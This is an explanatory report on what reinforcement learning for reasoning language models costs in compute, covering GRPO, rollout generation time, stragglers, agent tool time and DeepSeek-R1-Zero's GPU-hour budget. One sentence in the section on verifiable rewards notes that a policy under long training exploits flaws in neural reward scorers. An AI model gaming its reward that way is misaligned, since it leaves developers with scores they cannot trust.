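# What reinforcement learning for reasoning models costs in compute, and what academic budgets can reproduce

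## How reinforcement learning for reasoning works and how its compute is counted

Reasoning models are large language models that write out intermediate steps, often thousands of tokens (word fragments) long, before they give an answer. Developers produce them with reinforcement learning, in which a language model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. OpenAI released the first widely known reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 but did not publish its training method. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a model of comparable strength, and described the algorithm and its main settings in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek also trained a related model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, using what researchers now call zero RL, which applies reinforcement learning directly to a base model that has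 only been pretrained on a large body of text. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 problems of the AIME, a US school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

The algorithm is public and a university group can download a base model for free, but whether the group can check DeepSeek's claims, or find out why the method works, depends on how much hardware the training takes. The published recipe was also incomplete, so a group trying to reproduce the results may also need compute for failed runs. When researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University applied the same algorithm to Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model with 32 billion parameters, their first run reached 30% on the AIME, where DeepSeek had reported 47% from the same base model. They reached 50% after making several changes to the algorithm, which they describe in *DAPO* (2025).

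### The training loop

In reinforcement learning the model being trained goes by the name of policy, since it amounts to a rule that gives a probability to each possible next token. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, lay out the cycle in roughly this order:

1. A controller draws a batch of B questions from the training set.
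2. Generating engines, the same kind of software that serves chatbots, use the current policy to sample G answers to each question. G is the group size. Each complete answer, reasoning included, is a rollout (the word also names this phase), so one cycle yields B × G rollouts.
3. A program scores every rollout.
4. The trainer turns the scores into advantages, numbers that fix how hard to push each rollout's probability up or down, and changes the policy's weights accordingly.
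5. The new weights go to the generating engines, and the next batch begins.

For each update to R1-Zero, DeepSeek used 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or 512 rollouts. Each rollout could be up to 32,768 tokens long at first and 65,536 later. To save time, DeepSeek generated 8,192 rollouts at a time, split them into 16 batches, and trained on each batch once.

The scores in step 3 are verifiable rewards, which a program can compute without human judgement. A mathematics answer earns 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs a set of tests. DeepSeek added a second reward, of equal weight, for keeping the reasoning inside prescribed markers. It avoided using neural networks to score reasoning tasks because a policy under long training finds and exploits their flaws, and because retraining them takes additional compute. Relying on verifiable rewards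 restricts the subject matter. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training set because a program cannot easily tell whether they are correct.

The checker need not be perfect, at least on a small scale. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, trained a one-billion-parameter model on school arithmetic problems with a checker that gave the wrong verdict 10% of the time. Two runs achieved 91% and 106% of the gain from a checker without these errors. A checker that looked only at the answer's format produced 16 to 30% of that gain.

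Step 2 distinguishes this kind of training from earlier methods. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (training on answers written in advance) use a fixed set of text, which the trainer can prepare once and go through several times. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates the training text, and every update changes the policy. The update formula estimates how to improve the model that produced the rollouts. After enough updates, the current policy differs from that model, so the old rollouts contain mistakes it no longer makes and lack solutions it has only begun to find.

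*DeepSeekMath* (2024) measured the effect by training a 1.3-billion-parameter model on its own correct answers, sampled either from the starting model or from the current model as it changed. The two versions performed about equally early in training, but sampling from the current model later gave clearly better results. This fits the explanation, since by then the model had moved away from its starting point.

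Training on slightly stale rollouts does little harm if the trainer corrects for the staleness. The usual correction multiplies the advantage by the ratio of a token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated it. Clipping then stops rewarding further movement once the ratio leaves a band around 1 (commonly 0.8 to 1.2). In Hou's experiments, training on stale rollouts without clipping lowered accuracy by 4 to 6 percentage points, and clipping recovered the whole loss. This correction let DeepSeek make 16 updates from one round of generation before it had to generate new rollouts.

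### From scores to a learning signal

A score of 1 carries little information by itself, because on an easy question nearly every rollout earns it. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* introduced and DeepSeek then used for R1-Zero, compares each rollout with the other answers to the same question. For a group with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

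where std is the standard deviation. Take a group of eight answers with three correct, scored 1 or 0. The mean is 3/8 = 0.375, and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625) ≈ 0.484. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ +1.29 and each wrong one (0 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ −0.77. If only one of the eight had been correct, it would have received +2.65 and the others −0.38, so a rare success gets a stronger push. Every token in a rollout shares the rollout's advantage. An answer of 10,000 tokens thus yields a single number, which cannot show which step of the reasoning deserved the credit.

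Dividing by G − 1 instead of G when computing the standard deviation changes these values (to +1.21 and −0.72 in the example), and *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice among the factors that affect the quality of the estimate. ByteDance scored wrong answers −1 instead of 0, which doesn't change the values because the formula cancels any shift or rescaling of the scores.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies, compares each rollout with the predictions of a critic. The critic is a second network, usually about as large as the policy, that learns to predict the final reward from every point in the answer and adds to the memory and compute required. In DeepSeek's comparison on mathematics problems, PPO with a common default setting did considerably worse than GRPO but came close to it after tuning.

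If all eight answers are correct, the mean is 1 and every numerator is 0, so every advantage is 0 (implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero). The advantages are also 0 if all eight answers are wrong. In both cases the policy learns nothing from the question, although the engines have generated eight complete answers to it. Gholipour and colleagues call such groups degenerate.

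Groups of answers that are all right or all wrong are common when a question is very easy or very hard for the policy. If the policy solves a question with probability p, a group of G answers is all right or all wrong with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For groups of eight, that is about 2% at p = 0.375 and 66% at p = 0.95 or p = 0.05. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that drawing answers one at a time until both a right and a wrong one have appeared takes 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 draws on average. That is 3 draws at p = 0.5, 20 at p = 0.95 and 100 at p = 0.99.

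Real runs go through both regions. Without examples in the prompt, Hou's base model answered 0.08% of the questions correctly, mostly because it produced rambling text instead of an answer. Almost no group carried a signal. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy to 18.3%, and training from there succeeded. Later in a run, the problem is groups in which every answer is correct. The ByteDance researchers saw the share of these groups keep growing during training, and *Cross-Epoch Adaptive Rollout Optimization for RL Post-Training* (2026) shows the share of questions with mixed results falling sharply during GRPO training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Hard questions remain a source of waste throughout. In *P^2O* (2026), all six answers were wrong for 28.2% of the problems classed as hard.

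A question that gives no training signal in one step may give one in another. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) tracked 156 problems over five runs with groups of eight, and every problem gave a signal in at least one run. The hardest class contributed to 2.14 updates per run on average, compared with 5.26 for easy problems.

ByteDance fixed this by discarding degenerate groups and sampling until the batch was full of mixed ones. This was the last change added in *DAPO*, and it raised the AIME score from 42% to 50%. It also made training steps a poor measure of compute, because a step is a weight update and the count leaves out the discarded groups. ByteDance reached 50% in half as many steps as DeepSeek took to reach 47%, but that doesn't mean it used half the compute. According to *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, this kind of sampling normally takes multiple rounds of generation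 per update, with five given as an example.

### GPU-hours, FLOP and dollars

A GPU-hour is one graphics processor in use for one hour, so a server with eight of them running for a day uses 192. An hour spent waiting for data counts as much as an hour spent calculating at full speed. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, so a FLOP count excludes waiting. Dollar figures usually come from multiplying GPU-hours by a rental price. DeepSeek, for example, put R1-Zero at $202,000 by assuming $2 for each of 101,000 GPU-hours. Rental prices differ between providers and change from year to year, so GPU-hours with the chip named are better for comparing runs. Gholipour and colleagues choose a stricter measure, the accelerator-hours a method needs to reach a given accuracy, because a method can use fewer tokens and still take longer.

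FLOP counts rest on the rule of thumb that a model with N active parameters takes about 2N FLOP per token for a forward pass and about 6N for a training pass. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, explains that each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which gives the 2N. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change and takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives the same figures, and researchers still use them as the standard, for instance in *Truncate or Not?* (2026).

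Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only part of the network, so their compute per token depends on active parameters, not total parameters. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the starting point of R1-Zero, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. A forward pass therefore takes about 74 billion FLOP per token, and a training pass takes about 222 billion.

The rule leaves out most of the computation for attention, the operation by which each token draws on earlier ones. This computation grows with the length of the text. The omission was under 10% for GPT-3 and its contemporaries, but it is larger for long reasoning. The fuller formula in the scaling-laws paper adds 2 × layers × context length × width to the forward pass, where width is the size of the vector that represents each token. For a standard model with a width of 4,096 and a context of 32,768 tokens, the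 extra term is about two-thirds of 2N.

To apply the rule to a GRPO group, suppose a 7-billion-parameter model writes eight answers of 4,000 tokens each, or 32,000 tokens in total. Generating them takes 2 × 7 billion × 32,000 ≈ 4.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, and the update takes three times that, 1.3 × 10¹⁵. (DeepSeek's version also runs the answers through a reference copy of the model, to keep the policy from drifting too far, which adds 2N FLOP per token.) At its rated speed of just under 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, an Nvidia H100 would finish generation and the update in about two seconds, but no real system comes near that speed. FLOP totals like these come from a formula, as *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) states for its own figures, and do not measure how long any chip was busy.

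Comparing GPU-hours across chips requires a conversion factor, and no single factor is correct. The table gives Nvidia's rated figures for the server versions of four common chips. The last column gives two ratios calculated from those figures, the lower for memory speed and the higher for arithmetic speed.

| Chip | 16-bit arithmetic (trillion FLOP per second) | Memory speed (terabytes per second) | Memory (gigabytes) | One hour, in A100-hours |
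|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 2.0 | 80 | 1 |
| H100 | 989 | 3.35 | 80 | 1.6 to 3.2 |
| H800 | 989 | 3.35 | 80 | 1.6 to 3.2 |
| H200 | 989 | 4.8 | 141 | 2.4 to 3.2 |

The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China under US export rules, with the links between chips cut to less than half their speed. An H800-hour is worth roughly an H100-hour within one server, but it can be worth less in large runs, where chips exchange data constantly. Measured ratios may well fall outside the other ranges too, because the newer chips can calculate in 8-bit precision, which the A100 supports only for whole numbers, and the H200's larger memory lets it work on more answers at once.

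Updating the weights is mostly arithmetic, so it falls toward the upper end of the range. Generating text falls toward the lower end because it depends heavily on how fast the chip can read its memory. The lower end matters more for reinforcement learning than the FLOP count suggests. Generation is only a quarter of the arithmetic by the 2N and 6N rules, but it takes between about half and over nine-tenths of the running time in the measurements that Gholipour and colleagues collect.

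## Why generating answers takes most of the training time

Generating a token takes a third of the arithmetic that training on it takes, but generation usually runs longer because a GPU can't process as many tokens at once. During an update, the answers already exist, so the trainer can pass thousands of tokens through the model together. Generation is sequential because each token depends on all the earlier ones. The model writes an answer one token at a time, a process called decoding, and each token requires a pass through the whole network. An answer of 10,000 tokens therefore takes 10,000 passes in sequence. A second GPU can write a different answer in the meantime, but it can't work on later tokens of the first answer until the earlier ones exist.

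Generation also includes prefill, in which the model reads the question. Prefill is quick because the whole question is available from the start. *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (2026) found that decoding took over 90% of generation time at every answer length and GPU arrangement it tested.

### Memory speed limits decoding

For each pass, the GPU has to move the model's weights from its memory to its arithmetic units. A 16-bit weight occupies 2 bytes and takes part in two operations per token, so decoding a single answer performs about one operation for every byte it reads. An H100 could perform about 295 in the same time, since its rated speeds are 989 trillion operations and 3.35 trillion bytes per second. One answer on its own therefore keeps about 0.3% of the chip's arithmetic capacity busy. (NVIDIA lists 1,979 trillion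 operations per second for 16-bit arithmetic. That rate applies to sparse models, in which half the weights are zero, and a data sheet from NVIDIA (2024) explains that other models get half of it.)

The software that generates answers uses the GPU more fully by decoding many answers at once. Schreiber, writing for the German company Aleph Alpha, explains that each decoding step reads the weights once for the whole batch, however many answers it contains. If the weights were all the GPU had to read, about 295 simultaneous answers would keep its arithmetic units fully busy.

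Decoding also has to read the KV cache, which stores intermediate values called keys and values for every token so far. Storing them saves the model from recomputing them, but each new token needs all of them. *How fast can an LLM go?* counts the weights and this cache as the two things each decoding step must transfer. Answers share the weights but can't share the cache, because each answer has its own, as imec's *What is your GPU* points out.

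The following example puts the two costs together. It rests on these assumptions:

- The model has 7 billion parameters in 16-bit precision, which occupy 14 gigabytes.
- One H100 does both the generating and the updating. It reads its memory at the full rated speed.
- The GPU decodes 64 answers at once. Each grows to 16,000 tokens, so the average context over the whole of generation is 8,000 tokens.
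- The cache takes about 57 kilobytes per token, as in the open model Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers × 4 heads × 128 numbers × 2 for a key and a value × 2 bytes).
- The update needs 6N FLOP per token and runs at 40% of the chip's rated arithmetic speed.
- Scoring the answers and copying the new weights take no time.

At the average context of 8,000 tokens, the cache for all 64 answers takes up 64 × 8,000 × 57 kilobytes, or about 29 gigabytes. Each decoding step reads this cache and the 14 gigabytes of weights. Reading these 43 gigabytes at 3,350 gigabytes per second takes about 13 milliseconds. The arithmetic for the 64 new tokens requires 2 × 7 billion × 64 ≈ 9 × 10¹¹ FLOP, which the chip could do in 0.9 milliseconds. Decoding therefore uses about 7% of the chip's peak arithmetic speed.

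Updating the model on the same 64 tokens takes three times as much arithmetic as decoding them, or 2.7 × 10¹² FLOP. At 40% of peak throughput, the update takes 6.8 milliseconds, about half as long as decoding. Over the complete answers, generation takes 207 seconds and the update takes 109. In this example, generation accounts for a quarter of the arithmetic but 66% of the time.

Generation would take longer than 207 seconds in practice, because no real engine reads memory at its full rated speed all the time. But a reference model of the kind DeepSeek used would add another forward pass, which takes about 36 seconds at the same efficiency, and counting the arithmetic for attention would lengthen the update by nearly a quarter. These two additions would make the gap much narrower, though generation would still take longer.

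Decoding more answers at once has limited benefit. At 8,000 tokens of context, each additional answer adds 0.46 gigabytes of cache, which takes ten times as long to read as the answer's arithmetic takes. Even an unlimited batch would therefore reach only about 10% of the GPU's peak arithmetic speed. In practice, the memory fills up first, at about 144 answers. According to Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, reading an H100's entire 80 gigabytes once takes 24 milliseconds. A GPU with full memory can therefore add at most about 42 tokens per second to each answer, regardless of how many answers it is generating.

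### Longer answers enlarge the cache

The cache grows with every token, so the last tokens of an answer take longer to generate than the first. Reading the weights takes the same time at every step, so the total time spent on it grows in proportion to the answer's length. The total amount of cache the GPU reads grows with the square of the length, so an answer twice as long requires four times as much cache reading. The table repeats the example for other average context lengths, with all other assumptions unchanged.

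| Average context (tokens) | Cache for 64 answers (gigabytes) | Time per decoding step (milliseconds) | Share of peak arithmetic | Decoding time ÷ update time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 17% | 0.8 |
| 4,000 | 15 | 8.6 | 11% | 1.3 |
| 8,000 | 29 | 13 | 7% | 1.9 |
| 16,000 | 59 | 22 | 4% | 3.2 |

The last column somewhat exaggerates the trend because it leaves out the arithmetic for attention, which also slows updates at long contexts. Including it would bring the ratio in the bottom row to about 2.2. On the other hand, answers with an average context of 16,000 tokens grow to 32,000 by the end, when 64 of them would need 117 gigabytes of cache. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the engine would have to generate fewer answers at a time, and each read of the weights would produce fewer tokens.

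The base model also affects how much memory the cache needs. Llama 3.1 8B is only slightly larger than Qwen2.5-7B, but its cache takes about 131 kilobytes per token, more than twice as much. Its weights and the cache for 64 answers of 8,000 tokens total about 83 gigabytes, which would not fit on one H100.

Answers also tend to get longer during training. *History Rhymes* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tracked a 32-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics with 64 GPUs and a limit of 16,000 tokens per answer. The average answer grew from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens in 320 steps. *FastGRPO* (2025) reported that generation took about 6 times as long as the update at first and over 20 times as long later. An estimate of a run's total compute based on its first few steps can therefore be far too low.

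The ratio of generation time to update time rises because each generated token becomes slower relative to each trained one. The growing cache and answers that run much longer than the rest both have this effect. *FastGRPO* attributes the rise partly to generation time increasing in proportion to answer length, but longer answers also give the update more tokens to process. If both times grew in proportion to length, the ratio would stay at 6.

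### Stragglers leave processors idle

In synchronous training, the simplest form, the update can't begin until every answer in the batch is complete. An unusually long answer, called a straggler, therefore delays the update for the whole batch.

Suppose that one of the 64 answers in the example runs to 64,000 tokens, four times the length of the others. (DeepSeek's later limit for R1-Zero was slightly higher.) When the other 63 are finished, this answer still needs 48,000 tokens, and the GPU has to read the whole model and the answer's cache to generate each one. That is about 16 gigabytes per token, which takes 4.9 milliseconds to read. The remaining tokens take 233 seconds, during which the GPU uses 0.3% of its arithmetic speed. Generation time rises from 207 to 440 seconds, and its share of the total rises from 66% to about 79%. The 48,000 extra tokens make up less than 5% of the text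 in the batch but take more than half of the generation time.

Estimating this step's GPU-hours from its FLOP count would give a figure too low by a factor of two to nearly four. Dividing the step's total FLOP by 40% of the H100's peak speed gives about 150 seconds, with or without the straggler, but the step takes 316 seconds without it and 554 with it.

Real batches also contain a few answers that take much longer than the rest. *EfficientRollout* (2026) timed the answers of Qwen2.5-7B in one round of generation. Half of them finished within 13 seconds and 99% within 30, but the round lasted 88 seconds, so the last 1% took up two-thirds of it. Llama 3.1 8B had an even longer tail. In *SortedRL*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that 80% of the answers in a batch of 512 finished within 3,000 tokens, while 5% ran up to the limit. In their end-to-end test, the ordinary training setup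 had an idle share of 74%.

When several GPUs generate answers, some finish before the others and run out of work. In the 64-GPU run, the first GPU to finish sat idle for about 76% of the generation phase. He and colleagues put the overall idleness of current systems at over 46%.

*TAILROLL* (2026) found that even a perfect distribution of answers across engines would have saved almost no time. Generation takes at least as long as the longest single answer and at least as long as the average work per engine, so the larger of these two times is a lower bound. The measured time was never more than 4.5% above this bound and usually within 1% of it. In every configuration, the longest answer set the bound on average. The bound assumes that each answer's decoding speed is fixed, so a system that speeds up the longest answer can still beat it.

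A large batch almost always contains a straggler, an answer much longer than the rest. If one answer in a hundred is a straggler, a batch of 64 has a 47% chance of containing at least one, and a batch of 512 has a chance above 99%. In the runs reported in *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation*, a batch of 128 contained 2.8 extremely long answers on average. DeepSeek generated answers for R1-Zero in much larger rounds, which almost certainly included some very long ones, but each round supplied 16 updates, so the trainer had to wait for stragglers only once per round. Other systems train on whatever answers are ready or cut long ones short, which reduces the waiting but can affect what the model learns.

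### Groups without a signal take just as long

Groups of answers that are all right or all wrong give no training signal, but they take as much GPU time as any others. If the trainer leaves them in the batch, the update processes them too, so generation's share of the time stays the same, although part of both phases is wasted. If the trainer discards them and generates replacements, as ByteDance did, only the generation time goes up. If half of all groups carried no signal in the example without a straggler, filling a batch of 64 useful answers would take about 414 seconds of generation for the same 109-second update, and generation's share would rise from 66% to 79%. Replacing discarded groups in several rounds can add still more generation time, since each round may have its own straggler.

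*Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (Jiang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2026) measured how long a 1.5-billion-parameter model took to generate answers at different batch sizes. Above a certain batch size, the time grew in proportion to the number of answers. Most training batches are larger than this, so discarding half of the answers wastes roughly half of the generation time. In small batches, extra answers add less time because each reading of the weights serves every answer in the batch.

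### Measured shares

The share of training time spent on generation varies widely between runs. The table lists measurements for tasks in which the model answers in a single turn. The figure from *SRT* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is an average over four training algorithms, one of which also uses tools.

| Source | Model | Longest answer | Hardware | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gholipour and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | lengths taken from ordinary use | 16 Ascend 910B | 49% |
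| Gholipour and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | the same lengths, scaled up | 16 Ascend 910B | 58% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | – | 4 A40 | at least 50% |
| *EfficientRollout* | Qwen2.5-7B | – | – | 64% (58 to 71%) |
| Chang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | – | – | 65% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 16,000 tokens | H100 and AMD MI300X | up to 70% |
| He and colleagues | 32B, code | 16,000 tokens | – | 84% |
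| He and colleagues | 32B, mathematics | 16,000 tokens | – | 91% |
| He and colleagues | 32B | 32,000 tokens or more | – | over 95% |

Answer length explains much of the spread. The lowest and highest shares both come from models with 32 billion parameters, so model size can't be the main reason. Gholipour and colleagues replayed the lengths of requests to a Microsoft cloud service from October 2024 instead of letting their model choose its own answer lengths. Most of those requests needed no long reasoning, and the lengths were scaled up for the second measurement. Their 49% is a fair figure for short answers but probably too low for a reasoning model late in training, partly because it averages only the first 60 steps. By contrast, He and colleagues measured production runs with long reasoning.

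Batch size also affects the share of each step spent on generation, as separate timings from Chang and colleagues show. Generation took 31.8 of 42.9 seconds per step with GRPO (74%) but only 44.1 of 81.7 seconds with ByteDance's algorithm (54%). Each generated token took 84 microseconds in the GRPO run and 33 in the other, which implies that the second run generated about 3.5 times as many tokens per step. The rest of the step took 3.4 times as long. The larger batch therefore reduced the generation time per token, as expected when more answers share the weights, while the update time per token stayed about the same. The two runs used different sets of mathematics problems, so batch size may not be the only cause.

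In the same tests, PPO spent 66% of each step on generation. Its generation time was almost identical to GRPO's, but it also trains a critic, which lengthens the rest of the step. A run can therefore have a lower generation share simply because other work takes longer, without being more efficient.

Newer chips can raise generation's share of training time. Both phases run faster on an H100 than on an A100, but the update speeds up more because arithmetic speed rose more than memory speed. On an A100, decoding in the worked example would take 21.7 milliseconds per step and the update 21.5, so generation would take about half of the time instead of two-thirds. An academic group with older cards may therefore see a lower share than a company would for the same run, but still wait longer for the result.

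### When updates or checkers take longer

When contexts are short, the update can take longer than decoding, as in the first row of the table of contexts, where the average context is 1,000 tokens. Early training on easy questions can be in this range, especially with a small model whose cache is also small.

Training several times on the same answers also reduces the share of time spent generating them. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) used four L40S cards to train a model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check each proof. At each step, generating and checking 512 attempts took about 120 seconds, and each training pass over them took about 70. Generation and checking therefore took 63% of the time with one pass and 36% with three. The paper's runs still finished within 36 hours.

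*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes training at a larger scale, with a 35-billion-parameter model that writes programs, submits them to a checker and revises them. Each training step took about an hour, with just over half spent on the update and about a third on generation. The update may have taken longer than generation because it has to process the checker's messages as well as the model's own text. Those messages lengthen the training text, but the model doesn't have to generate them.

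Checking normally takes little time. *Not all tokens are needed (NAT)* (2026) treats it as so much less demanding than a forward pass that it counts the two as one stage. That is reasonable for mathematics problems with a known final answer. Even checks that take minutes can be a small part of the total time. *Dockerless* (2026) timed 7,680 rollouts in which a model repaired software. The average rollout took 2,308 seconds, and scoring it added between 41 and 180 seconds, depending on the checker. The slowest checker, which explored the code in several steps before giving a score, took 7.2% of the total time.

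Checking can take longer than generating when the model must wait for a check before it can continue. In the theorem-proving experiments of *RLVP* (2026), a program verified each step of a proof. The GPU generated a step in milliseconds, then waited seconds for the result because the checking program ran on CPUs. The GPU was nearly idle during the wait, but its memory was full, so it could not easily run more proofs. A faster GPU would have made little difference, and *RLVP* instead recommends running many checkers for each GPU.

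### Tools and tasks with several turns

Developers increasingly train models to act as agents, which use tools such as a web browser or a command line over many turns. In each turn, the model writes a few lines, calls a tool and reads the result. A rollout then contains both the model's text and the tools' output, and its running time includes the time the tools take to run.

Rollouts also take most of the training time in agent tasks. *PEARL* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and rollouts took 81.8% of the time even though generation had four times as many GPUs as the update. In *ROSE* (2026), rollouts took over 70% of agent training time. These figures are not directly comparable with those for single answers because they include time spent running software as well as decoding.

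*TVCACHE* (2026) found that tool calls took 43% of the average rollout's time in command-line tasks, 12% in questions about videos and 7% in database queries. Some calls in the command-line tasks were very slow, and at the 99th percentile tools took over 92% of the rollout's time. A faster GPU or a shorter chain of reasoning would barely shorten such a rollout.

While one rollout waits for a tool, the GPU can work on others. *MCP-Universe RL* (2026) describes a training system that does this by running many rollouts at once and preparing new tool environments in the background. Overlapping rollouts keeps the GPU busy in the middle of the generation phase but not at its end, when only the slowest rollouts remain. *BunshinRL* (2026) notes that in synchronous training a single long browser session or test run can delay the whole batch, and speeding up the model alone does not remove the delay.

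Agent training therefore has two kinds of stragglers: rollouts in which the model writes a lot, and rollouts in which the tools take a long time. *Heddle* (2026) measured both output length and tool time in a coding task and found that both were short for most rollouts and very long for a few. The slowest rollout took more than four times as long as the median. In *ROSE*, three-quarters of the rollouts finished in at most 30% of the time the slowest one took.

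Multi-turn generation also shifts some work from decoding to prefill. After every tool call the model has to process the result, and a simple system makes it process the entire conversation again. If each of 20 turns adds 1,000 tokens, the conversation ends at 20,000 tokens, but the model will have processed 210,000. Keeping the KV cache between turns avoids this repetition but uses memory while the tool runs. *ROSE* found that reusing the cache this way made generation up to 3.4 times as fast when GPUs were scarce.

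In prefill, as in an update, the GPU can process many tokens at once, and arithmetic limits the speed. Adding GPUs therefore helps more with prefill than with single long answers, where the last unfinished answer decodes at the same pace however many other GPUs are idle. In *ROSE*'s tests with Qwen3-8B, adding GPUs cut the average generation phase from 607 to 435 seconds.

Agents also need hardware other than GPUs. *AgentCgroup* (2026) examined coding agents on 144 tasks in ordinary use, not training. The model's own work took 40 to 45% of the total time. Setting up the software environment and running tools took the rest, and much of the tool time went to running tests. A training run can prepare environments in advance, so its proportions will differ, but it may have to run hundreds of them at once. Even the Lean experiments in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, which used only four GPUs, needed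 48 to 64 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of system memory to check the proofs. GPU-hour totals leave out this equipment, which a university group also has to obtain.

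## What DeepSeek-R1-Zero cost to train

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 H800s for about 198 hours, using about 101,000 GPU-hours. *DeepSeek-R1* writes the number of chips as "64*8", and some accounts omitted the asterisk. HyperAI Super Neural's *DeepSeek‑R1 Costs $294K to Train*, for example, gives 648 chips, but that many would have used 128,000 GPU-hours in the same time, which doesn't match DeepSeek's own total.

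DeepSeek first published the cost figures below in September 2025, in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the peer-reviewed *Nature* version of its paper. The dollar amounts assume a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating fine-tuning data for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
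| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

R1 took about 80 hours on the same 512 chips. (DeepSeek also gives the time as "about 4 days", which would be 96 hours, but the 41,000 GPU-hours in its table fit 80.) DeepSeek started R1 from the base model instead of continuing R1-Zero's training. It fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand cleaned-up R1-Zero answers and then ran reinforcement learning. It used the resulting model to collect about 800,000 examples, fine-tuned the base model on those, and finished with 1,700 more steps of reinforcement learning. R1's total should include the R1-Zero run because this method needed R1-Zero's answers.

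### Settings and number of rollouts

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps. Each step updated the weights once, using 16 answers to each of 32 questions, so the full run used 10,400 × 32 × 16 ≈ 5.3 million rollouts. The GPU-hours average out to about 69 GPU-seconds per rollout, or a little under 4 cents at DeepSeek's price.

DeepSeek used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and a weak penalty (coefficient 0.001) for drifting from a reference copy of the model. It replaced the reference copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so the penalty limited how fast the model changed more than how much it could change overall.

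The number of training questions is less certain. At 32 questions per step, the run drew 332,800 questions, which DeepSeek describes as 1.6 passes through the data. That implies a set of about 208,000. But the paper lists only 88,000 reasoning questions: 26,000 in mathematics, 25,000 in coding, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic. Both figures can be right only if R1-Zero trained on questions missing from that list.

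DeepSeek raised the limit on answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, and both the average length and the accuracy jumped. The final model scored 77.9% on AIME, and 86.7% when graded on its most common answer from several attempts at each problem.

Some changes appeared only late in the run. On MATH, a set of competition problems graded by difficulty, accuracy on the three easiest levels quickly reached 90 to 95% and stayed there, while accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90% during training. DeepSeek also counted how often the model wrote "wait", which often marks where it starts rechecking its work. The word was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent after step 8,000. A replication that copies DeepSeek's settings but stops after a few hundred steps would end well before that point.

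### How much arithmetic the run needed

Estimating the amount of computation requires an average answer length, and DeepSeek published answer length as a curve over the training steps. In the January 2025 version of the paper, the curve covered roughly the first 8,000 steps, and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing in AI, read an average of about 4,000 tokens off it. Answers had reached about 8,000 tokens by the end of those steps. If answers in the remaining 2,200 steps averaged 16,000 tokens, the average for the whole run would be about 6,500, and the last fifth of the steps would have produced about half of all the text.

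An average of 8,000 tokens is therefore a generous round figure, and it gives 43 billion tokens in total. V3-Base uses 37 billion parameters per token, so by the 2N and 6N rules, generating and training on each token takes 8 × 37 billion ≈ 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP. The whole run needs about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP.

At their rated 16-bit speed, the H800s could have performed 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP in 101,000 GPU-hours. The run used about 3.5% of that. The table shows how the estimate depends on the assumed length.

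| Average answer (tokens) | Total text (billion tokens) | FLOP | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 21 | 6.3 × 10²¹ | 1.7% |
| 8,000 | 43 | 1.3 × 10²² | 3.5% |
| 12,000 | 64 | 1.9 × 10²² | 5.2% |
| 16,000 | 85 | 2.5 × 10²² | 7.0% |

These figures leave out the reference copy's forward pass, which raises the 3.5% to 4.4%, and the compute for attention. V3 stores its KV cache in compressed form and does extra arithmetic to use it. According to Epoch AI, this arithmetic about doubles the FLOP per generated token at a context of around 5,000 tokens. Counting both the forward pass and attention would bring the share to about 5%.

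The compressed cache also makes memory speed a weaker explanation for slow decoding in V3. Epoch AI notes that, unlike most language models, V3 is limited by arithmetic rather than memory speed when contexts are long. Something other than memory speed must have kept the chips from doing more arithmetic.

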